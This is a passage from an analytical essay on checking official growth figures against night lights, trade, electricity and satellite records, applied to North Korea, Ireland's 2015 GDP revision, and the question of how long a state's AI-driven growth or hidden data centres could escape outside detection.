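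Some of the new light has a local cause. Daily NK reports that measured light around a greenhouse farm near the border city of Sinuiju rose almost twelvefold between April 2024 and April 2026. The greenhouses are real investment, but growing vegetables under lamps produces far more light per unit of GDP than mining coal does. Radio Free Asia's *Border cities bright at night as North Korea goes solar* (2026) attributes Sinuiju's brighter nights to a boom in solar power, which is another form of electrification.

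Even after these increases, Pyongyang is not bright for a capital. 38 North found that Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia, was 35% brighter per unit of area in June 2026. Ulaanbaatar also covers more land and has fewer than half as many people, so 38 North's figures imply that it gives off more than five times as much light per resident.

### Trade, cars and the price of corn

Because the lights are ambiguous, other records matter more in North Korea than they would elsewhere. *Studying Economic Black Holes* (Haggard, Kim and Lee, 2025) reviews the methods researchers use there, including trade data, market prices and surveys of refugees.

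Chinese customs records confirm a recovery, but trade with North Korea passed its pre-pandemic level only in December 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026). It reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years, though inflation accounts for some of the rise. Satellites had detected a change much earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Satellites show North Korea profits from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine* describes an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, which found that North Korea had brightened between 2022 and 2024, especially around military ports.

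Russia probably explains the difference in timing. It has supplied food, oil and weapons technology in exchange for North Korean weapons and troops, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery*. None of this needs to pass through Chinese customs. Neither Russia nor North Korea has much reason to publish figures on it, and mirror trade statistics are of little use when both partners want to keep the trade secret.

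Researchers can also count objects in satellite images. Jeong and Park (2025), in *There No Sanctions in Sight from the Satellite*, combined images with interviews and found more private cars in Pyongyang and larger oil storage facilities at the port of Nampo. The added storage might only mean that the state is stockpiling fuel, but the increase in cars suggests that people are also using more of it. More cars are also harder to dismiss than brighter lights, which the regime could turn on temporarily.

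Market prices give mixed evidence on whether ordinary people have benefited. The Korea Economic Institute thinks living standards have gained little, because rice costs more than five times what it did in May 2024. But 38 North's *North Korea's Recent Economic Recovery and the Sustainability of the Regional Development Policy* (2026) attributes most of the inflation to a decision to raise wages by an average of twentyfold from late 2023. It instead uses the price of corn relative to rice. Corn is cheaper, so when people become poorer they switch to it and its relative price rises, as happened in 2002, 2009, 2017 and 2020. Since 2024 the ratio has fallen, which suggests that real incomes have held up. A poor rice harvest could also lower the ratio, so the lower ratio is better evidence against a fall in living standards than for a large rise.

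Specialists noticed the brighter nights fairly quickly. 38 North's *A Fresh Look at North Korea at Night* (2023) described Pyongyang's brightening in April 2023 and linked it to decorative lighting and floodlit building sites. The international press picked up the story three years later, after foreign visitors had described ride-hailing apps and new towers. The satellite data had been available throughout, but few people had concluded from them alone that the economy was growing.

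Most analysts now accept that North Korea's growth is real. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Pyongyang's boom* calls it real but dependent on Russian cash, Chinese trade and illicit income. *The DPRK Economic Outlook 2025/2026* (2026), from the South Korean state research institute KDI, is more cautious. It reports improvement in some sectors but leaves open how widely that improvement has spread. None of the records gives a growth rate precise enough to replace the Bank of Korea's estimate.

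### Ireland's growth in 2015

North Korea's recovery involved lamps, ships, cars and concrete, but Ireland recorded far faster growth in 2015 with very little such physical activity. In July 2016 its Central Statistics Office raised its estimate of real GDP growth for 2015 from 7.8% to 26.3%. The main reason was that multinational companies had moved intellectual property, such as patents and software rights, to their Irish subsidiaries.

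Suppose an Irish subsidiary acquires the patents for a phone. It pays a Chinese factory $200 to make each one and sells it in Germany for $500. The $300 difference now counts towards Irish GDP, although the phone never enters Ireland and the same workers make it in the same factory as before. German customs officers record an import from China, so trading partners' figures for goods would not link the phones to Ireland.

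Night lights would not have helped either. With an elasticity of light with respect to GDP of 1.15, growth of 25% should make a country about 29% brighter, but a transfer of patents doesn't require more lighting, electricity or rail freight. If Irish statisticians had left the profits out, none of these checks would have revealed the omission. Tax records would have been more useful, since Ireland's corporation tax receipts rose by nearly half in 2015.

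The statistics office later introduced modified gross national income, which removes much of the effect of foreign-owned intellectual property. For 2016 it came to about €189 billion, compared with GDP of €276 billion. An economist who checked Irish growth against night lights would have concluded that the official figure was too high. It was too high as a description of what people in Ireland were producing and earning, even though the statisticians had followed international accounting rules.

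## Which traces would AI-driven growth leave in these records?

AI-driven growth would only partly resemble Ireland's. Software and advice leave as little physical trace as a transferred patent, but the computers that produce them are expensive, usually cross at least one border, and use a lot of electricity. If AI also runs factories, those factories need raw materials and their products need transport. These stages would affect different records, and some would be much easier to hide than others.

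### Imported computers and GDP

The first stage of AI-driven growth is building data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. In the third quarter of 2026, US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while GDP grew at 3.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

Most of this equipment comes from abroad, so buying it barely changes American GDP. Suppose a company in Ohio buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan. As with stockpiled oil, the purchase and the import cancel out in GDP, but Taiwan's customs service records $100 million of exports. If the company also pays local builders $10 million for a hall to house the servers, American GDP rises by $10 million.

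The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the whole boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He calculated that third-quarter spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP, and assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports (about 90% for computers and 10% for construction). He then ran the increase through the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, which also allows for effects such as higher interest rates.

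Furman puts total spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. On those figures, the imported part of the extra spending is about $330 billion a year, and the gain in GDP is about $100 billion. The boom would therefore appear more than three times as large in trading partners' records as in American GDP. Furman left out productivity gains from using AI, which he considers small so far.

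Other estimates also show a large offset from imports. Federal Reserve economists calculated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and their parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

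Anyone looking for an AI-driven boom in trade records would need figures for individual products. Furman found that the overall American trade balance had hardly changed, because the deficit in AI equipment grew while the rest of the deficit shrank.

Trade in a single product can change enormously. Taiwan recorded $3.4 million of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase was visible in Taiwan's export records, without access to Malaysian statistics.

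South Korea's exports should also rise, because its factories make much of the world's memory for AI chips. But the value of those exports would overstate the increase in quantity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand from data centres has pushed up memory prices. If the value of a country's memory imports doubles while prices rise by 50%, the quantity has risen by only a third.

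### Chips that take another route

Taiwan's figures could not show whether the computers stayed in Malaysia. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so some buyers have reason to route them through other countries. Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

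Some of the $3.2 billion gap may have an innocent explanation, since servers made in Malaysia may have reached China through third countries. But the gap is also consistent with smuggling, because American rules give the seller a reason to hide the destination, while the Chinese buyer may have little reason to deceive Chinese customs.

China's own records reveal more than the Malaysian figures do, which is a weakness if the aim is to catch the Chinese government hiding something. It could remove servers from its published import data, as Russia did with integrated circuits. That would leave the Malaysian figures, which show only $0.6 billion.

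Records of individual shipments show far less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the American research organisation C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap that Juniewicz found. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and considers the total almost certainly too low.

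Trade figures for servers can miss AI hardware, partly because some shippers declare it as something else. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Later that year they stopped a $12.2 million shipment whose papers described electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Falsely described shipments still add to total trade.

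In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Licence applications should give American officials more information about the buyers, though outsiders may never see it.

A Chinese company can also rent computers in another country, such as Malaysia, which American rules generally allow. The chips and electricity then appear in Malaysia's figures, while the company in China gets the results. Epoch AI leaves this rented capacity out of its estimates of smuggling because no chips enter China. An analyst who judged the company's AI use by China's chip imports or power consumption would underestimate it, even if the records were accurate.

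Domestically made chips leave less trace in trading partners' records. Huawei runs a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, on its own Ascend chips. No foreign customs service records the sale of an Ascend chip to a Chinese data centre, although it may record memory or manufacturing equipment that Huawei's suppliers buy abroad. But this route currently seems to provide much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outsiders were also able to estimate Horinger's capacity without a partner's export figures.

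### How much electricity is a gigawatt?

Wherever the chips come from, they need power. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW), about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, uses this much in a year of constant running:

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Whether anyone would notice depends on the country's size. The world total below comes from the International Energy Agency's forecast *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), and the small country is hypothetical.

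| Area | Electricity use (TWh a year) | Share taken by a 1 GW data centre |
|---|---|---|
| World | 28,600 | 0.03% |
| China | 10,400 | 0.08% |
| Japan | just under 950 | 0.9% |
| A small country | 30 | 29% |

China's electricity use rose by about 500 TWh in 2025, so one such site would have accounted for less than 2% of the increase. To add one percentage point to the growth rate of electricity use, data centres would need 104 TWh more than the year before, or about 12 GW running constantly. That is more than a fifth of the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. Even then, the extra point might not stand out, because the growth rates of electricity use and GDP can easily differ by two points for other reasons.

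In the small country, the same gigawatt would raise electricity use by almost a third. The government would find the increase hard to explain without a new aluminium smelter or something similar, and the country would probably need new power stations or imported electricity.

AI-driven growth shows up more clearly in electricity records when they are broken down by industry. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of all electricity use. Their use grew by 17% that year, while use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of world demand.

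Data centres make up a larger share of the growth in electricity demand than of total demand. The IEA expects them to account for almost half the growth in American electricity use to 2030, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia. Where other demand is nearly flat, a data centre boom can account for most of the change in electricity use even if data centres are not a large part of the total.

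Grid operators have better information than the public. The power drawn by servers in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, a very different pattern from the demand of office blocks. But most outsiders see only monthly or yearly totals, and the IEA found that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. In China, the industry breakdown comes from state-owned companies, which could report a data centre's consumption under another category.

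A data centre with its own gas turbines might not appear in grid figures. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. These sites would still need gas, so fuel deliveries would be the record to check.

Satellite images that show buildings and equipment, rather than light at night, are another option. The IEA uses them to track data centres built specifically for AI, whose capacity more than tripled in 18 months. A server rack the size of a refrigerator can produce as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers, and the cooling equipment takes up a lot of space.

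Finding a data centre does not show how much it produces. Its computers might be answering customers' questions or training a model that has yet to earn anything, or the building might be half empty. Operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and then fill the building gradually, so planned capacity is a particularly poor guide to current output.

### What the computers produce

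If AI mainly helps make goods, the older checks work fairly well. An automated factory that doubles its output of machines needs roughly twice the steel, which trains or lorries have to deliver. Economists can estimate these requirements from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, as Damon Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

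The same tables can also help detect underreported output. If a country uses far more steel, copper and power than its reported output requires, it may be making more than it reports. Analysts would first have to rule out stockpiling, and old tables would be misleading if production methods had changed.

Automated factories would probably add less night light than ordinary ones, because robots can work in the dark and a factory without employees doesn't need new housing nearby. Newly lit land tracks growth better than the rest of the light record does, so an elasticity estimated in places where factories employ many people could understate growth from automation.

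If AI produces software, research or advice, these records would hardly change, except for the electricity the computers use. A new drug formula or missile design, for example, is a file, so it would not appear in customs or rail freight records.

Company accounts and tax records can capture revenue from AI even when nothing physical changes hands, so statisticians can see some of this output today. Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output, while AI's effect on productivity across the economy appears small so far.

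A ministry that uses AI for its own research doesn't sell the results. National accountants usually value government services, and software that an organisation writes for itself, at what they cost to produce. If AI let a state laboratory do ten times as much research on the same budget, its recorded output in current money would stay the same, and the growth would be missing from GDP even if every official reported honestly.

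### More work from the same power

AI output can also outgrow its inputs because each task is getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five standard tests of AI performance, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

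One of their examples is a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Costs fell about 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins, not from computers doing more with the same electricity.

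The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre could do ten times as many of the same tasks after a year while still using 8.76 TWh annually, so its electricity records would show no growth.

Better use of chips has a similar effect on trade records. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data. Counting imported chips by their raw computing power would have missed a large part of the increase in agent capacity.

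So far, electricity use has kept rising despite greater efficiency, because people have found more demanding uses for AI. Generating a video or running an agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. In the year that AI-focused data centres used 50% more power, the main AI developers reported a fivefold rise in revenue. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but they suggest that revenue per unit of electricity more than tripled. Electricity records would therefore have shown that the industry was growing but badly understated how much.

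A 13-fold fall in cost also doesn't mean 13-fold growth in anything people value. A firm that needs its contracts translated once won't buy more translations of them because the price has dropped. Even if customers buy more, the official growth rate depends on the deflator, the price index used to convert revenue into real output. Suppose a company sells a million tasks at $1 each and, a year later, 13 million at 7.7 cents, so its revenue is still about $1 million. Its official real output rises 13-fold if the index captures the fall in task prices, but doesn't rise at all if statisticians use an index of ordinary software prices that hasn't changed.

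AI could even reduce some of the proxies. A program that plans better delivery routes lets a haulier serve the same shops with fewer kilometres and less diesel. The IEA estimates that established uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopt them widely. It also found that the extra economic growth AI might bring would raise energy demand by only 1–4% by the same year in its modelling, because most of the growth would be in services that use little energy. The two effects might roughly cancel out, leaving almost no sign of the growth in total energy use.

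### How soon would growth become physical?

Some researchers think rapid growth would soon spread beyond software. If AI can do any job a person can do remotely, it can also operate a robot, and robots can build more robots. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, call the resulting growth in physical production an industrial explosion.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case. He used American input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and assumed that machines could do all the work in them. He then calculated how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested all its output in new factories, power stations and robots. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output,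 output would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows much more slowly partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. More factories are of little use without workers to run them. Manufactured workers would remove that limit, and Binder thinks they would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. This leaves out electricity, repairs and idle time, but the robot would still pay for itself quickly if those doubled the cost.

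AI-driven growth of this kind would be very hard to conceal. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two, which means growth of 19% a year at first and then 41%. In China, 19% growth would add nearly 2,000 TWh in the first year, about four times the increase in 2025. Investors would also bid up the prices of machinery, and a country that could not make enough would buy more from its trading partners.

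Binder's calculation shows how fast production could grow once machines can do all physical work, but not when they will be able to. A commentator who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder for Forethought's podcast, objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder writes that current systems are not close to matching people across all the work people do.

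He addresses some likely bottlenecks. If people still had to do one task in 20, for example, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He also argues that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But those years matter a great deal for checking growth figures, because AI might already do much of a country's research, programming and administration while its robot factories were still too few to affect national totals for steel or freight.

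Demand is another reason to expect physical growth eventually. An architect with AI can draw a thousand plans for a kitchen, but the client wants one kitchen built. As plans become almost free, further gains depend on the joiner and the plumber. This argument applies less to a government that wants better weapons designs or code-breaking, because it may value the research long before it builds anything.

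*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill, distinguishes three phases, the first of which is human labour under AI direction. If AI showed existing workers how to run existing factories better, materials and freight could start to rise well before anyone built a robot workforce. The increase would be harder to recognise as AI-driven because it would look like an ordinary good year for industry.

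Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in expanding industry, even if they were slower to develop the most capable AI. Such states could direct labour, land and power to new factories with less opposition. Outsiders also have most reason to doubt these states' growth figures, so records of freight, fuel and machinery imports would matter more there than official figures for factory output.

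## How long could a state's AI-driven growth go unnoticed?

No published study appears to measure how long a country could hide rapid growth. Researchers have discussed how fast an AI-driven economy might grow and how well inspectors could find secret data centres, but not when trade or electricity figures would reveal such growth. Outsiders can still make a rough estimate, because they know how late each record is published and how much it varies for ordinary reasons.

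### How late the records appear

The publication lag is the time between an economic event and the release of the data that record it. Most agencies publish on a regular schedule, and the usual delays are roughly these:

| Record | Period covered | Delay after the period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Korean trade | First 10 days, first 20 days and full month | About a day |
| Taiwanese trade | Month | About a week |
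| Night lights, single images | Night | Hours to days |
| Night lights, cleaned averages | Month | Several weeks |
| Electricity use, China | Month | Two to three weeks |
| Electricity use, United States | Month | About two months |
| GDP, China | Quarter | Two to three weeks |
| GDP, United States | Quarter | About four weeks |
| Output of Indian states | Year | Up to 18 months |

The figure for India comes from EconoTimes' *RBI Study Tests Night Lights and Google Searches for State Growth*. The wait also includes the period a figure covers. A factory that opens in China on 1 January first affects the quarterly GDP figure released in mid-April, three and a half months later. Complete data from trading partners can take longer still, and the data Fernald and colleagues used were at least seven months old.

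### When a gap stands out from the noise

Suppose a government reports normal growth while the economy grows by an extra g a year. A proxy such as electricity use responds with an elasticity of β, measured against true GDP. After T years, the proxy is higher than the official figures would lead anyone to expect by

gap = βgT

The proxy also varies for other reasons. If its yearly growth has a random error with standard deviation s, and each year's error is independent, the variances add up to s²T. The standard error of the gap is therefore s√T. By the usual convention, a gap stands out once it exceeds two standard errors:

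βgT > 2s√T

T > (2s ÷ βg)²

With s at 8% and β at 1, hidden growth of 10% a year takes (16 ÷ 10)², or 2.6 years, to stand out. Hidden growth of 30% takes 0.3 years, because tripling the growth rate cuts the time ninefold. If the proxy barely responds to the hidden activity, with β at 0.1, hidden growth of 30% takes 28 years. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that detection time depends heavily on whether the proxy records the kind of growth that is hidden.

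The formula understates how long reliable detection takes. At time T the average gap only just reaches the threshold, so the chance of noticing it is about one half. For a 98% chance, the observer must wait four times as long, which means ten years for hidden growth of 10% and just over one year for 30%. There would also be false alarms. If analysts checked 200 countries that report their growth honestly, four or five would exceed the threshold by chance.

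The formula also assumes that errors accumulate, but some don't. A cloudy quarter distorts one satellite reading but doesn't affect later ones, so a comparison of the first and last readings has about as much error after five years as after one. With errors like these, the gap stands out after 2s ÷ (βg) years. In the example with β at 1, that is 1.6 years for hidden growth of 10% a year and about half a year for 30%.

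Other errors push in the same direction every year, so waiting longer would not help. If switching to LEDs lowers a country's annual light growth by three percentage points, and β is 1, the switch would mask hidden growth of 3% a year for as long as it continued. Gibson and colleagues found a steady decline in American light while GDP was growing, which is an error of this kind.

### Substituting published error sizes

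Of these records, only night lights have error estimates that fit the formula. Henderson and colleagues' results for developing countries imply an error of about 36% in light growth over thirteen years, or roughly 10% a year (36 ÷ √13) if the error accumulated evenly. Beyer and colleagues compared light in each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier and estimated the variance of the error in that growth at 252, so s, its square root, is 15.9 percentage points.

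| Basis | β | s (%) | Years to detect 10% hidden growth | Years to detect 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, developing countries | 1.15 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Beyer and colleagues, developing countries | 1.55 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Beyer and colleagues, rich countries | 0.27 | 15.9 | 139 | 15 |

The last row is much less certain than the others. Its error comes from the developing countries, and 0.27 is a simple regression coefficient with a standard error of 0.25. The true response of light to GDP could be zero, and then lights would never reveal the growth. It could also be about 0.76, and then lights would take two years to reveal hidden growth of 30%. The table excludes the very low elasticities that Gibson and colleagues report for American and Chinese counties because those measure how GDP changes with light, not how light changes with GDP.

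Routine data cleaning could make detection slower than the table suggests. Beyer and colleagues discarded the highest 5% of light growth rates because most of those readings are noise. With β at 1.55, hidden growth of 30% in a year would raise light by about 46%, and the same filter might delete that reading. An analyst looking for a sudden boom would have to examine the extreme readings one by one.

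Electricity data could reveal hidden growth much sooner. If growth in electricity use usually differs from GDP growth by two percentage points, as in the earlier example for China, and β is 1, hidden growth of 10% would stand out after (4 ÷ 10)² years, or about two months. This holds only if the state reports its electricity use honestly.

### Using several records together

Combining proxies shortens the wait. If their errors are independent and the analyst weights them efficiently, the detection times combine like this:

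1 ÷ T = 1 ÷ T₁ + 1 ÷ T₂

Hidden growth that would take three years to detect with one proxy and six years with another would take two years to detect with both. Four equally good proxies cut the time to a quarter of what one would need, so hidden growth of 10% in the first example would stand out after eight months instead of 2.6 years. Adding a poor proxy to a good one helps little. If detection takes two months with electricity data and four years with night lights, it still takes about two months with both.

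Shared errors reduce the gain. A heatwave raises electricity use for homes and offices alike, and one ministry can falsify several series at once. For k equally good proxies whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the detection time becomes

T × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

With four proxies and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the detection time falls only from 2.6 years to 1.6 years. Adding more such proxies could never bring it below 1.3 years. A second series from the same satellite therefore helps less than one from a foreign customs office.

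### Why faster growth is easier to see and harder to keep up with

An economy that doubles every year grows by 19% in three months, so data that are three months old always show outsiders an economy well below its present size. At today's normal growth rates, an economy grows by about 1% in that time.

The table combines this delay with the detection formula, again using s = 8% and β = 1. Growth rates are logarithmic, which makes little difference at 10% but means that a doubling counts as 69%.

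| Hidden growth | Time until the gap stands out | Time including a three-month delay | Extra output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 31 months | 34 months | 32% |
| 30% a year | 3.4 months | 6.4 months | 17% |
| Doubling every year | 0.6 months | 3.6 months | 23% |
| Doubling every three months | About a day | 3 months | 102% |

Slow hidden growth is hard to distinguish from noise in the data, while very fast growth can add a lot to an economy before the data are published. On these assumptions, a state growing at around 30% a year would have grown the least by the time anyone noticed. If growth were much faster, publishing statistics sooner would help to catch it earlier, but making them more accurate would hardly help.

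When growth accelerates, old data becomes more misleading. Forethought's post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes an economy that reinvests output in more AI labour, so that its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Such an economy might double in a year, then in six months, then in three. After the third doubling, three-month-old data would show half its actual output and growth rate. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

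### Imported chips and new factories

A state that bought its computers abroad and built factories to go with them probably could not hide the expansion for more than a few months. Trade in a single product is noisy, but a boom can multiply the amount traded. Suppose a country's chip imports normally vary by 50% a year, then start growing tenfold a year, or 230% in logarithms. The formula gives a detection time of (100 ÷ 230)² years, or about ten weeks.

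Construction may reveal the growth before it starts, because outsiders can see a data centre site long before its computers produce anything. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images and building permits, and reports that they go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how well inspectors could enforce an international agreement on AI by finding the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They also report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them.

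Noticing that chips are arriving is easier than counting them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations had made the smuggling public, but the highest estimate of its size was still more than five times the lowest.

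A state could try to avoid foreign suppliers, but that would slow the growth it wanted to hide. Forethought points out that no country can make advanced chips alone without a very large short-term loss of output. It also expects much of the new manufacturing to happen where there are already factories and workers, so an American AI company might manufacture in Germany. Forethought considers whether a country could outgrow the others but doesn't address whether it could do so secretly, and it leaves out the possibility that others would intervene by force.

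### Domestic chips with a private power supply

A country that made its own chips and powered them from its own gas field would remove two of the best records, partners' exports and grid electricity, but observers could still look for its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out.

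Smaller data centres are much harder to tell apart from nearby buildings. A one-megawatt data centre can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre container. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

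To hide a one-gigawatt project by splitting it into one-megawatt sites, a state would need a thousand sites, each with power, staff and a data connection. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide. A state might instead understate the output of a known factory.

Even larger sites could go unnoticed if a state deliberately hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public databases are also far from complete. Epoch AI estimates that its own covered 46% (range 30% to 79%) of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. Most of the rest is probably not secret, but a hidden site would be one of many missing from the database.

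The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has come closest to estimating how much a state could conceal, as part of Plan A, its proposal for a US-China agreement to control AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group thinks inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes a related estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence". The range has an 80% probability, and the group says its staff disagreed about the subject.

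A state could hide an AI research programme more easily than an economic boom. The United States used about $219 billion of AI computing in 2025. A hidden project using 1.4% of that amount, or about $3 billion, could add noticeably to a large country's output only if its results were worth many times what the computers cost to run. Bigger hidden growth would need more chips, and the buildings and fuel deliveries would probably attract attention within a year or two.

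### Growth confined to software and research

The $219 billion figure comes from *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), in which Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure American AI output directly. They converted data centres' electricity use into hours of work by each type of chip, valued those hours at rental prices and checked the result against chip sales. They then adjusted for quality, using the falling price of AI models that reach a given test score and the falling amount of computing needed to train them.

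On this measure, American AI output grew about 24-fold in 2025, while physical computing grew only 3.1-fold and the cost of power doubled. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in computing was 36% of the growth in AI output, and the growth in power costs was 22%. The quality adjustment depends on test scores, which may not reflect economic value, so the 24-fold figure could far overstate the growth in useful output.

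Very little of this growth appeared in American GDP, although nobody was hiding it. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality improvements would have added at most two percentage points to growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if all of them had passed into final output. They do not think the actual omission is large enough to change the headline figures much. Coyle and Poquiz also expect signs of an AI transformation to be hard to see in current statistics, so a government might not know its own growth rate.

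A secret programme would be harder to measure. Outsiders could estimate its electricity use and perhaps how many chips it had, but they would have no prices or test scores for its models, so they could completely miss the gains from a better training method.

Suppose AI research and software added 30% a year to a country's true output, while data centres' power use rose by 2% of the national total each year. The elasticity of electricity use with respect to the hidden output would be only 0.07. With an error of two percentage points, the increase would take four years to stand out in national electricity use. Figures for data centres alone might show it much sooner, but the state could withhold them or report the power under another industry.

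People are another source of information. In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, one commenter argues that leaks and spying would largely stop once AI systems did the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country might then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months. Leaks about the research itself may largely stop, but people would still build the data centres, supply their power and notice that colleagues had moved to a secret project.

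Using the results would also expose them. Forethought argues that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing, made it easier for others to build similar systems. A state could avoid this by selling and publishing nothing, but it would give up most of the revenue. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

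Growth of this kind could plausibly stay out of economic records for several years and might then appear quickly. Korinek and McKelvey expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for human workers, its prices may stop falling so fast, and growth that was invisible in GDP could register "abruptly". Growth would also appear abruptly in physical records once a secret programme began to turn its designs into weapons or machines.

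### What a government gains by withholding figures

A government that expects its figures to reveal too much can stop publishing them. Outsiders then have no official growth rate to test and must compare the proxies with past trends or similar countries, which is less precise. Withholding figures also hides details that foreign records lack, such as which company imported a machine or which industry used the power. Satellite images and trading partners' customs data remain available, as they did after Russia closed its trade statistics.

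If a government stops releasing one data series on a known date, outsiders learn without a publication lag when it began to worry and what about. Stopping only the figures for data-centre electricity would reveal more than stopping all statistics at once.

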